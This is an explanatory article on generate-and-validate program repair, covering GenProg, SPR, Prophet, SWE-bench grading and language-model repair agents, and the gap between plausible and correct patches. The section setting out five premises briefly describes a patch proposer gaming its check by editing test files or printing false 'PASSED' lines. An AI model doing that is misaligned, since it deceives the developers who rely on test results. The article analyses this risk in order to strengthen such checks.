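# Generate-and-validate program repair as a model for proposing and checking AI-written patches

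## How generate-and-validate repair works

In generate-and-validate program repair, a tool automatically proposes a change to a faulty program, checks the changed version, and repeats until a change passes or it runs out of time or computation. An early and influential example is GenProg, a research system from 2009 that made random edits to C programs and kept the first version that passed the tests. AI coding agents now work in much the same way. A language model reads a bug report, edits the code, runs some tests and tries again if they fail. These models propose much better changes than GenProg did, but the check is often still a modest set of tests, and many of the method's potential failures come from weaknesses in that check.

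### Bugs, patches, tests and oracles

A bug is a gap between what a program does and what its developers or users want it to do. A patch is a set of edits to the source code, usually written as lines to delete and lines to add. Many patches are tiny. The sample patch in the *Evaluation Guide* for SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, adds one exception type to one line of SymPy, a Python algebra library.

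A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. A project's tests together form its test suite. Before a repair, a reproduction test fails because of the bug, and a fix has to make it pass. A regression test already passes before the repair, and checks that the fix doesn't break working behaviour.

The harness is the software that installs the program, runs the tests, stops them if they hang, and records the passes and failures it reads from the log. The oracle is the procedure the loop uses to decide whether to accept a candidate patch. In most repair systems, it accepts a patch when the harness has recorded a pass for every test. An oracle can accept an incorrect patch (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection).

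Because false acceptances happen, researchers distinguish plausible patches from correct ones. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) call a patch plausible if it passes every test in the suite the repair system runs. A correct patch gives the intended behaviour on all relevant inputs, including untested ones.

The whole loop fits in a few lines:

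```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    patch   = propose(program, description of bug, results so far)
    results = check(program with patch applied)
    if every result is a pass:
        return patch
return "no patch found"
```

The proposer, which implements `propose`, can be a mutation routine, a set of templates, or a language model. Its candidate space is the set of patches it can produce for a given bug, together with the order or probability in which it produces them. The `check` step applies the oracle. Some loops leave out "results so far" and generate each candidate without using earlier results, while others use each failure to shape the next attempt. The loop returns plausible patches, and showing that they are correct requires evidence from outside the loop.

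### GenProg, step by step

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) described the method that became GenProg. Genetic programming is a search technique loosely modelled on evolution. It keeps a population of programs, mutates and recombines them, and favours the ones that score well. The paper's running example is a short C function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When the first number is zero, the function prints the right answer and then loops forever.

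GenProg takes the source code, at least one failing test and some passing ones. For the divisor function, the failing test calls it on 0 and 55 and requires it to print 55 and stop. The passing test calls it on 1071 and 1029 and requires it to print 21. Without the passing test, GenProg could accept a candidate that only prints the second number, which is right for 0 and 55 but gives 1029 instead of 21 for the other pair.

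**Fault localization.** The next step narrows down where to edit. GenProg runs all the tests and logs which statements each one reaches. A statement that only the failing test reaches gets a weight of 1. If a passing test reaches it too, the weight drops to 0.01, or to zero in a second round of search. Statements that the failing test never reaches get zero, so GenProg does not edit them. In the divisor function, the branch that handles a first number of zero gets the highest weight. The heuristic is crude, but Weimer and colleagues found that without the weighting from passing tests, the search failed every time even on this small function.

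**Edits.** GenProg deletes a chosen statement, inserts another after it, or swaps it with another, with equal probability. It never writes a new statement but copies existing ones from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program missing a safety check in one place probably has a similar check in another. *GenProg*, the fuller 2012 account by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, explains that the system treats statements as units and does not directly modify the expressions inside them. This keeps the search small but puts many fixes out of reach.

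**Fitness.** Each variant gets a score:

fitness = 1 × (originally passing tests that it passes) + 10 × (originally failing tests that it passes)

A variant that does not compile scores zero. With five passing tests and one failing test, the unmodified program scores 5 and a full repair scores 15. A variant that fixes the bug but fails the other five tests scores 10, twice as much as the original, so the search can keep some badly broken programs and build a repair from them. GenProg keeps 40 variants at a time, favors those with high scores when choosing parents, exchanges edits between the parents, mutates the results and scores them again.

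The search ends when a variant passes all the tests, or after ten generations if none does. GenProg then removes edits from the passing variant as long as it still passes every test. In the 2009 experiments, this cut the average patch from about 54 lines to 4. For the divisor function, the search had copied in an `exit(0)` followed by an unnecessary subtraction. Pruning removed the subtraction, leaving the fix a person would write. Because pruning uses the same tests as the search, it also removes edits that matter only for untested behaviour.

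In the 2009 experiment, GenProg found patches for all ten programs, and successful runs took about three minutes on average. One of the programs, a small web server called nullhttpd, had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. When GenProg was given six passing tests, including one that sent a POST request, it rerouted such requests through code elsewhere in the server that checked the length. Weimer and colleagues then removed the POST test and ran the search again, and the resulting patch disabled POST requests altogether. They acknowledged that the method tends to remove faults by cutting functionality that no test protects.

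Three years later, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested an improved GenProg on 105 bugs in eight large open-source programs. They stored each candidate as a list of edits instead of a whole program, substituted a replace operation for the swap, and allowed GenProg to insert only code whose variables exist at the destination. The share of candidates that failed to compile fell from about 32% on the earlier programs to under 10% on the new ones. To save time, GenProg first ran each candidate on a random tenth of the passing tests, then ran the full suite only on the best. They reported repairs for 55 of the 105 bugs, at an average computing cost of $7.32 each. However, Long and Rinard cite a later audit which found that GenProg had correctly patched only one of the 69 entries they count as real defects.

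### The same loop with a language model in it

When an AI coding agent works on a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request posted on an open-source project's code page), every part of GenProg has a counterpart in the agent's process.

| Part of the loop | GenProg | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the bug | A failing test, supplied in advance | The text of the issue, plus any reproduction test the agent writes |
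| Behaviour to preserve | Passing tests, supplied in advance | The project's existing tests, as far as the agent runs them |
| Where to edit | Statement weights from test runs | Searching and reading the code |
| Candidate edits | Rearrangements of existing statements | Any text the model can write, in any file it can change |
| Feedback | A single score | Error messages and full test output |
| Stopping rule | First candidate to pass every test | The agent submits a patch or exhausts its budget |

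Designs vary (SWE-agent lets the model choose each command, while Agentless runs a fixed sequence of steps), but the table describes most of them. The top and bottom rows differ more than they may seem to, because GenProg cannot start without a failing test and cannot finish until that test passes. An agent often has only prose to start from, so it has to build part of its own oracle, and the basic design does not force it to build a good one.

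Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that an agent ran after it began editing, in 643 attempts at 110 tasks, and reran each check on the original buggy code. Of the passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the original code, so they provided no information about the bug. In 23.8% of the ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch whose only passing evidence came from such checks. These checks still have some use as regression tests, but they can't confirm that a patch fixes the bug.

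### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The standard way to grade agents on this kind of work is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built from 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 93,000 pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit to a project. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that also changed test files. Then they ran the tests before and after the human fix and discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and hands back a patch. Grading then goes as follows:

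1. The harness restores the project to its state before the human fix and installs it.
2. It applies the test changes from the human pull request.
3. It applies the agent's patch. A patch that will not apply, even after an automatic clean-up, scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the pull request touched and converts the log into a pass or fail for each test.
5. It compares the results with two lists. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing; PASS_TO_PASS holds those that passed both before and after it.

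The patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The FAIL_TO_PASS list contains reproduction tests, and the other list contains regression tests. About 60% of the tasks have only one FAIL_TO_PASS test. The median task has 51 regression tests, but they come only from test files that the pull request touched, so a patch can break something that another test file covers and still count as a success.

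Both the tests and the harness have to be correct. A patch can print its own "PASSED" lines, so the current grading code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* compares the log with the exit status of the test command. If the exit status indicates failure but the log lists no failures, the run does not count.

Le Goues and colleagues had built their set of 105 bugs in nearly the same way, by searching project histories for versions that passed tests an earlier version failed. But GenProg searched for patches using the same tests that were then used to judge its success. In SWE-bench, the harness adds the FAIL_TO_PASS tests only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot tune its patch to their results. This makes a SWE-bench score a better guide to correctness than a GenProg success was. It also makes the benchmark unlike daily work, where the developers' test for a bug typically arrives together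 with their fix, so an agent working on an open issue has only the visible tests.

The best model in the original paper resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by hand, was 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped using the subset, after an audit of tasks that models often failed found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". The scoring procedure is still a common template.

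### A worked example: the days in February

A small function shows how the parts interact. It should return the number of days in February, and its author has remembered only part of the leap-year rule:

```
def february_days(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. So February had 28 days in 1900 and 29 in 2000. The test suite checks that the function returns 28 for 2023, 29 for 2024 and 28 for 1900. The function passes the first two tests and fails the third, so the test for 1900 is the reproduction test.

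Consider three patches, each of which replaces the condition on the second line:

```
full rule:     year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
century rule:  year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
1900 only:     year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900
```

They all pass all three tests, so they are all plausible, but only the full rule is correct. The table gives each version's answer, with errors in bold. The suite does not test the years in the last two rows.

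| Year | Right answer | Original | Full rule | Century rule | 1900 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2024 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 1900 | 28 | **29** | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2000 | 29 | 29 | 29 | **28** | 29 |
| 2100 | 28 | **29** | 28 | 28 | **29** |

The two wrong patches show test overfitting, which means they pass the tests used to select them but fail on other intended behaviour. Adding a test for the year 2000 eliminates the century-rule patch, but the 1900-only patch still passes.

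The new test rejects the better of the two bad patches. Over a full 400-year cycle, the century rule gives one wrong answer, while the 1900-only patch leaves nearly all of the original bug in place and is wrong in three years of almost every cycle. The original function already got 2000 right, so the new test is a regression test, which can only catch a patch that changes the behaviour it checks. The 1900-only patch changes the function's output only for 1900, where the original was wrong, so no regression test can catch it. Catching it takes a second reproduction test, such as 2100, but a patch that makes exceptions of just 1900 and 2100 would then pass.

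If the function is for a payroll system that will only handle years from 1900 to 2099, the 1900-only patch is right on every relevant input, while the century rule is wrong for 2000. Which inputs are relevant depends on the developers' intentions, which the tests do not contain. A human reviewer would still reject the 1900-only patch on sight, which suggests that reading a patch can provide evidence that running it does not.

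GenProg, if it worked on Python, could not repair this function using only the function's own statements. The only condition it could copy is whether the year is divisible by 4. Both 2024 and 1900 are, so every rearrangement returns the same answer for both years, but the tests require different answers. If another part of the program contained the century rule, `if year % 100 == 0: return 28`, GenProg could copy it in above the existing check. The function would then pass the tests, and GenProg would stop.

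### The argument in five premises

People who trust an AI agent's patch because "the tests pass" are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument that needs five premises.

1. **The proposer produces correct patches.** For most of the bugs in question, at least one correct patch turns up among the candidates before the budget runs out. GenProg on the February function fails here, since no amount of testing can select a patch that nobody proposed.
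2. **A pass is good evidence of correctness.** Most of the candidates that pass are correct. With three tests for February this depends entirely on which candidates the proposer tends to write, because the tests cannot tell the three patches apart.
3. **A pass remains good evidence when the loop feeds results back.** A proposer that has seen the message "1900: expected 28, got 29" has everything it needs to write the 1900-only patch. The same test then says less about the patch than it would have said if the proposer had never seen its result.
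4. **The proposer does not exploit the oracle.** It earns its passes by fixing the program, and does not get them by editing the test file, printing a false "PASSED" or using some other weakness of the check. The border with ordinary overfitting is blurry, and the 1900-only patch sits close to it.
5. **People can strengthen the oracle at a bearable cost.** For February this is easy, because anyone can look up the right answer for 2000 or 2100. In most software no such table exists, and working out what the program should do on a new input may be the expensive part.

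If all five premises hold, a loop of proposing and checking can deliver code changes that developers may rely on. The fifth premise, which concerns a stronger oracle, matters because there is reason to doubt the three before it, namely that ordinary tests are good evidence, that they stay so under feedback, and that they stay so against a proposer looking for loopholes. A stronger oracle does not help with the first premise, because it can replace a wrong patch with a report of "no patch found" but cannot propose the right one.

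## The space of candidate patches

Long and Rinard cite a finding that, with at most two extra tests per defect, GenProg produces only the few correct patches within its reach. This leaves nearly all the other bugs without a patch. The first premise, that a correct patch turns up at all, depends on the candidate space. Three things define that space: the locations a tool may edit, the edits it may make there, and the order in which it tries the resulting patches.

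### Locations, edits and order

The number of candidate patches grows quickly. Suppose a program has 1,000 statements and fault localization has narrowed the search to 50 of them. GenProg then has about 100,000 possible single edits (50 × 1,000 insertions, about as many swaps and a few deletions) and about ten billion pairs of edits. If each candidate takes a second to test, testing all the single edits takes more than a day.

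So a tool's success depends heavily on how early it tries the faulty line. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Influence of Fault Space*, gave GenProg lists of suspicious lines that varied in accuracy but always included the faulty one. When the faulty line ranked below tenth, GenProg failed up to 60% of the time, even though its space contained the correct patch. The ranking also affected which patch it found. In one example, a method for adding complex numbers should return "not a number" if either input is not a number. GenProg inserted the missing check when the right line was at the top of the list. When that line was second, it replaced the addition with a statement that always returns "not a number", which also passed the tests.

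GenProg's evolutionary search is supposed to improve the order in which it tries candidates by building on promising ones. Qi, Mao and colleagues compared it with RSRepair, a simpler tool that searches at random. RSRepair needed fewer candidates and fewer test runs than GenProg on 23 of 24 buggy versions of seven programs. The fitness score probably explains much of this. With a single failing test, a candidate earns the ten points for fixing the bug only once it passes that test, so the score doesn't show when a repair is half finished. In *Advanced Techniques for Search-Based Program Repair* (2017), Timperley describes another obstacle. Suppose a fix needs statement A and then statement B after line 4. If GenProg inserts A first and B later, B goes directly after line 4, ahead of A, and the search can't go back and reorder them.

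### Does the fix already exist in the program?

GenProg only reuses existing statements, so its space contains a fix only if the program already contains the statements it needs. Researchers call this assumption the plastic surgery hypothesis. In *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis*, Barr, Brun and colleagues tested it on 15,723 commits (saved changes) in large Java projects. On average, they found 43% of a commit's lines in the version of the program just before the change, and they could rebuild 11% of the commits completely. About 30% of the reusable code was in the same file as the change. Searching code that had since been removed from the project turned up few additional lines.

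Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus (2014), in *Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?*, measured how many commits consist entirely of code that had appeared earlier in the project's history. Across six Java projects, between 3% and 17% of commits reused only existing lines, and between 31% and 52% reused only existing tokens (names, numbers, operators and the like). A tool that recombines tokens can therefore reach many more changes, but it has far more combinations to try. Restricting the search to one file makes it much smaller. In the logging library Log4j, the whole history contained 43,313 distinct lines, while the median file-level pool contained 57. Most of the Log4j commits that reused only old lines could have drawn them from the same file.

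These figures only partly support the hypothesis. A tool like GenProg needs every line of a fix, so finding 43% of them is not enough. Both studies also counted every kind of commit, not just bug fixes, although Barr and colleagues found no sign that the kind of change made a difference. GenProg's own successes are also weak evidence. Timperley points out that almost all the repairs from several search-based tools amount to deletions, which need no donor code.

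### Templates, synthesized conditions and learned ranking

Templates let a tool write some new code without considering everything the language allows. PAR, a Java repair tool from 2013, had ten templates derived from human-written patches. Martinez and colleagues counted four that still relied on reusing existing code.

SPR, which Long and Rinard, in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*, built for C programs, uses templates with blanks in them. It can tighten or loosen an `if` condition, put a condition around a statement, insert a conditional exit, initialize memory, replace a value, or copy a statement and alter it. The hard part is filling in the conditions. One of their examples is a crash in the interpreter for the programming language PHP. A function that creates date ranges accepts either one string or three other values, and it checks the string's length to tell which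 it has received. A null string has length zero, so the function treats it as the three-value case and follows a pointer that nobody has set. SPR repairs it as follows:

1. It picks out the `if` statement that checks the length, because the failing test runs the crashing branch and the 6,974 passing tests rarely do.
2. It changes the condition from `isostr_len` to `isostr_len || X`, where X is a blank.
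3. It reruns the failing test with different sequences of true and false for X, and finds a sequence that makes the test pass. If no sequence worked, SPR would drop the template, along with every condition that could have filled it.
4. It records the values of nearby variables and looks for an expression that is true where X has to be true and false where the passing tests need it to be false. It finds `isostr != 0`.
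5. It runs the full test suite on the result.

The patch does the same thing as the one the PHP developers wrote. Long and Rinard estimate that working in stages can cut the space SPR has to explore by two orders of magnitude.

In its standard setup, though, SPR can only write conditions that compare a variable with a value the variable took during a failing test. The failing test for the February function from the previous section uses the year 1900, so a Python version of SPR would write the 1900-only patch, `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`. The full leap-year rule needs arithmetic that these conditions don't include.

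Prophet searches the same space as SPR in a different order. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, trained it on human patches from other projects to estimate how likely each candidate is to be correct. Leaving out the constants that make the probabilities sum to one, the estimate is:

P(patch) ∝ (1 − β)^r × exp(φ · θ)

Here r is the location's rank in the fault localization list and β is a number between 0 and 1, so the factor on the left is larger for more suspicious locations. The vector φ lists features of the patch and the code around it, such as whether the patch puts a condition around a function call. The vector θ holds the learned weights. In another PHP bug, the interpreter printed an error message when it should not have. The correct patch put a condition around the message. Another patch returned from the function before the function had filled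 in its result, and it also passed all 6,957 tests. Prophet ranked that patch lower because its learned weights penalize a return placed before an assignment.

SPR and Prophet can be compared directly because they share a space of patches and a set of tests. That space contains correct patches for 19 of the 69 real defects in the GenProg benchmark. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of them with SPR's hand-written ordering and for 15 with Prophet's learned one. When Long and Rinard removed the features that track how a patch uses the program's variables, Prophet's total fell to 10. Neither tool fully avoided GenProg's tendency to delete functionality. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury found in *Angelix* that many of SPR's plausible patches still do this.

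### What happens when the space grows

When the search space contains correct patches for only 19 of 69 defects, a natural response is to enlarge it. Long and Rinard tried this in their 2016 analysis of SPR and Prophet. They let the tools edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without a richer set of conditions and a richer set of replacement values. This gave 16 configurations and, over 69 defects, 1,104 search spaces. They looked for a correct patch in each space. For the 24 defects with a correct patch in at least one space, they then ran both tools on every configuration for up to 12 hours per run. The 768 runs took over 9,000 hours of processor time.

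No configuration contained a correct patch for the other 45 defects, about two thirds of the benchmark, so the first premise failed for them before any test ran. Of the 24 defects that did have correct patches, 15 had at most one in any space, and none had more than four.

Plausible patches were much more common than correct ones. In its standard configuration, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for defects outside PHP, of which seven were correct, and 285 for the PHP defects, of which 18 were correct. The table compares Prophet's standard configuration with its largest one. Every row except the last gives a number of defects.

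| Prophet's result | Other programs, standard | Other programs, largest | PHP, standard | PHP, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch somewhere in the space | 6 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| First patch to pass is correct | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| A wrong patch passes first | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Time runs out before any patch passes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Average number of patch templates | 46,378 | 574,325 | 26,512 | 356,105 |

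(The middle rows cover only defects with a correct patch in that space.)

The largest space held correct patches for 24 defects, up from 19, but Prophet returned a correct patch first for only 6, down from 15. SPR fell from 11 to 7. Long and Rinard give two reasons. More candidates take longer to test, so the tool may run out of time before it reaches the correct one. More candidates also include more wrong patches that pass, and the tool stops if it finds one of those first. The February function shows the second problem. The larger space still lacks the correct patch, but its richer conditions allow "greater than", so SPR could also write `year > 1900`, which passes all three tests but is wrong for 1896 and 2100.

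The table also shows that most of the losses outside PHP came from wrong patches that passed first, while those in PHP came mainly from running out of time. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, compared with 773 in the next largest suite in the benchmark. For three PHP defects, the suite rejected every patch the tools tried except the correct ones. This explanation is plausible, but PHP differs from the other programs in more than its tests, and Long and Rinard did not rerun the search with part of the PHP suite removed.

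Their figures on human review fit the explanation, however. They imagined a developer who reads the first ten passing patches for each defect and stops at a correct one. In PHP, where the tests filtered well, the order hardly mattered. Prophet's standard order gave the developer correct patches for 11 defects, and a random order would give 10.4 on average. Outside PHP, where the tests filtered less well, the figures were 5 and 2.1, so Prophet's order more than doubled the yield. A tool can also get a better mix of candidates by targeting one kind of bug, as ClearView did with security flaws.

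### A language model as a candidate space

A language model writes a patch one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the issue text, the code it has read and what it has written so far. The probability of a whole patch is the product of the steps:

P(patch | issue, code) = P(token 1 | issue, code) × P(token 2 | issue, code, token 1) × …

Almost any patch has some probability under this formula, so very few correct patches are strictly out of reach, whereas SPR could not generate a correct patch for those 45 defects at all. But a patch with a one-in-a-billion chance is effectively out of reach too. In practice, the first premise therefore depends on whether a correct patch is likely enough to appear within the budget. A later section covers how that chance grows with repeated sampling.

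Training on human code replaces much of what templates and ranking did in earlier systems. Prophet also learned from human patches, but it could only reorder candidates that its templates had produced, whereas a language model can use what it learned in training to write new ones. Asked to fix the February function, it would probably write the full leap-year rule. Neither the program nor the tests contain that rule, but it appears many times in the training data, and the function's name is a strong enough clue to it. If the person reporting the bug also mentions that 2100 is wrong, the model is much less likely to write a patch that handles only 1900.

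Language models tend to produce correct patches early. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), four open models wrote 200 patches per bug, and most of the correct ones were among the first 30. One model, CodeLlama, produced a correct patch as late as number 118. By comparison, the first correct template in Prophet's standard space ranked about 3,500th on average for PHP and about 11,400th for the other programs. The bugs are different, and both sets of figures leave out bugs with no correct patch, but the choice of bugs is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

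The freedom to write anything also has drawbacks. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, a Claude model and a DeepSeek model on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. Between 21.0% and 55.9% of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and the task. The researchers then read 812 of the patches. Ninety would not compile, most often because they referred to a method or variable that didn't exist. More commonly, patches edited code that hadn't caused the bug, and these made up 45.9% of the defective patches. Another 18.5% were in the right place but took the wrong approach. Finding the right location was also GenProg's main difficulty in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

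### Agentless and SWE-agent as search procedures

Agentless and SWE-agent, two influential systems from 2024, search the model's distribution in different ways. Agentless follows a fixed pipeline:

1. The model reads the issue and an outline of the repository and names suspicious files. It then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to particular places to edit.
2. The model writes a number of alternative patches for those places.
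3. The pipeline runs existing tests on the patches, along with a reproduction test that the model has written from the issue. It then chooses among the survivors by a vote, favouring the patch that the model has produced most often.

The reproduction test is included because, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes, developer tests may be unavailable. The vote uses evidence that SPR and GenProg lacked, namely the model's own probabilities. The assumption is that a patch the model writes repeatedly is more likely to be right than one it writes once.

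SWE-agent gives the model commands for moving around the repository, editing files and running tests, which the model can use in any order. The model sees the output of each command before it picks the next one, so each output changes the distribution from which the next edit comes. For instance, if a test fails in an unexpected file, the model can read that file.

With Agentless, a mistake in localization carries over to every patch the model writes for that location. SWE-agent can recover from such a mistake, but one run tends to follow one theory of the bug, and a wrong theory can use up the whole budget. A simple remedy is to run the agent several times from scratch. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 runs of Passerine, an agent modelled on SWE-agent, on each of 178 bugs from Google's internal tracker.

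Much of the work since then has focused on giving the model better evidence before it edits anything. Cai and colleagues describe systems from 2025 and 2026 that use a repository's documentation or development history, and others that have separate steps for reproducing the bug and recording what the program does as it runs. Explicit search has also returned, with a language model writing the candidate patches. *PSearch* (2025) reports correct fixes for 201 of 835 Defects4J bugs, compared with 162 to 180 for four earlier tools built on language models.

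### Do the old ratios carry over?

Long and Rinard found hundreds of wrong patches that passed the tests for each correct one. Wu and colleagues caution that such ratios are specific to the tools that produced them. Language models are likely to differ because SPR's ratio comes from counting patches, whereas a model's results depend on how probable each patch is. Thousands of wrong conditions for the February function would pass the three tests, but their number hardly matters if a model writes the full rule nine times out of ten.

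None of these studies repeats Long and Rinard's count for a language model, which would require sampling many patches for each bug and judging every one that passes. Researchers have instead measured how often a passing patch is correct, usually counting by bug. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual review of 31 patches that GPT-4o wrote for crashes in the Linux kernel. All 31 stopped the crash, but the researchers judged only 10 to be probably correct. Another 7 were helpful but did not fix the root cause, and 14 were wrong. The table lists this result with the others.

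| Tool and bugs | Passed the check | Judged correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg, 224 Defects4J bugs (Wen and colleagues) | 27 bugs | 5 | 19% |
| SPR, 69 defects in C programs (Long and Rinard) | 38 bugs | 11 | 29% |
| PSearch, 835 Defects4J bugs (*PSearch*) | 280 bugs | 201 | 72% |
| Passerine, 78 bugs reported by people (Rondon and colleagues) | 20 bugs | 14 | 70% |
| Passerine, 50 memory and threading errors (Rondon and colleagues) | 39 bugs | 31 | 79% |
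| Passerine, 50 tests that depend on running order (Rondon and colleagues) | 34 bugs | 12 | 35% |
| GPT-4o, kernel crashes (*Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*) | 31 patches | 10 | 32% |

Language models do better than the classical tools in most rows, but the rows aren't strictly comparable. SPR is counted as fixing a bug only if its first passing patch is correct, while Passerine is counted as fixing one if any of its 20 runs matches the developers' fix in meaning. Users of Passerine would still have to pick out the right run. Matching the developers' fix is also a strict standard, because a valid fix that behaves differently counts as wrong. Defects4J has been public for over a decade, so models may have seen its fixes in training. They are less likely to have seen the fixes for Google's bugs, which are internal and date from the summer of 2024. The models in the last four rows are also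 well behind today's, so the number of bugs they fixed is weak evidence of what a current agent can do.

Even with those caveats, the share of passing patches that are correct varies widely between kinds of bug. The only check on the kernel patches was that the crash no longer happened, and fewer than a third were probably correct. Passerine's results range from 35% to 79% with the same agent and model.

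It is also unclear whether Long and Rinard's trade-off applies to agents. Giving an agent more tools, more files or a longer run enlarges its space of candidate patches, and Wu and colleagues point out that drawing more candidates gives a selector more chances to find a valid fix but also more chances to encounter an incorrect patch that passes an incomplete check. None of the studies above ran an experiment like the one in 2016, which would hold the model and the tests fixed, widen what the agent may do, and measure whether correct patches become rarer among those it submits.

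The evidence for the first premise is also strongest for small changes. Rondon and colleagues compared SWE-bench with 2,000 bug fixes from Google's tracker. Almost all the SWE-bench fixes changed fewer than 100 lines, but only about 40% of Google's did, and Google's also touched more files. Google's bug reports also gave fewer clues to where the bug was. 18% of them mention at least two terms that look like names from the code, compared with about 60% of SWE-bench issues. To keep the task manageable, they tested Passerine only on bugs whose fixes were under 150 lines. It found a patch equivalent to the developers' for 17.9% of the human-reported bugs.

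## Plausible patches and correct patches

The second premise is that most patches that pass the tests are correct. In the results at the end of the previous section, the share that were correct ranged from 19% to 79%, but not all the studies used the same definition of "correct". Some researchers checked whether a patch was semantically equivalent to the developers' fix, while others read each patch and judged it themselves.

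### Correct, identical, or just better than before

Nobody can test a patch on every relevant input, so researchers often compare it with the developers' fix. Requiring identical code would reject some correct patches. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' code, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the program.

A looser standard asks only whether the patch improved the program. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, call this relative correctness. They define a program's competence domain as the set of inputs on which it does what the specification requires. For programs that always give the same output for the same input, a patched program is strictly more correct than the original if

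competence domain of original ⊂ competence domain of patched program

In other words, the patched program must get right everything the original got right, and at least one more input.

The February function shows how these standards differ. The 1900-only patch corrects one wrong year and changes nothing else, so it is strictly more correct. The century-rule patch leaves far fewer errors, but it is not more correct under this definition because it breaks 2000, which the original got right, and no number of corrected years can make up for that.

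| Patch | Passes the tests | More correct than before | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Century rule | Yes | No | No |
| 1900 only, with a test for 2100 added | No | Yes | No |

In the last row, a loop that accepts only a full pass discards an improvement. Diallo and colleagues showed why this matters by putting three errors into a short program that writes a number as the difference of two squares. A mutation tool then made 48 variants, each with one operator changed. None was correct, so such a loop would have stopped there, but two were strictly more correct on the test inputs. The researchers started again from one of those two, then from one of its improved variants, and recovered the correct program in three steps.

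*The bane of generate-And-validate program repair* (Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and Mili, 2021) argues that benchmarks hide the difference between making a program more correct and making it fully correct, because they usually contain one fault at a time. Removing a program's only fault does both. Large programs have many faults, and nobody expects one patch to remove them all.

Relative correctness is also easier to test for. The patched program has to pass every test that the original passed, plus at least one that the original failed. But the tests only sample the competence domain, so a patch can pass them and still break behavior they don't cover.

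*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that better tests cannot fully solve this problem. Without a full specification, a test suite is only a partial oracle, and overfitting follows from undecidability, the fact that no procedure can answer certain questions about programs in every case. This rules out a perfect general-purpose checker, but researchers still have to measure how often a passing patch is wrong.

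### The audit of GenProg, RSRepair and AE

The first large measurement found poor results for the classical tools. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the published patches of GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a deterministic relative of GenProg. (A different Qi worked on RSRepair.) They applied each patch, recompiled the program, reran the tests and compared the output with the right answers. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality.

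| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Defects originally reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 | n/a |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 | n/a |
| Plausible patches among them | 110 | 44 | 27 | n/a |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 | n/a |

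The 105 defects are the GenProg benchmark from the first section, and RSRepair's 24 are among the 55 that GenProg had reportedly fixed. The audit covered only RSRepair's first five patches for each defect. "Deletion" here includes inserting a single `return` or `exit`, which stops the code after it from running.

Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 were not even plausible. Each gave a wrong result on at least one test that it had supposedly passed, because of errors in the harness and the test scripts. The test script for the PHP interpreter is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so a broken interpreter could affect its own test results. The harness also ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so it counted some crashes as passes. In libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited normally,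 not that the image it produced was correct. Of the 304 patches, 167 were for PHP and 137 for libtiff.

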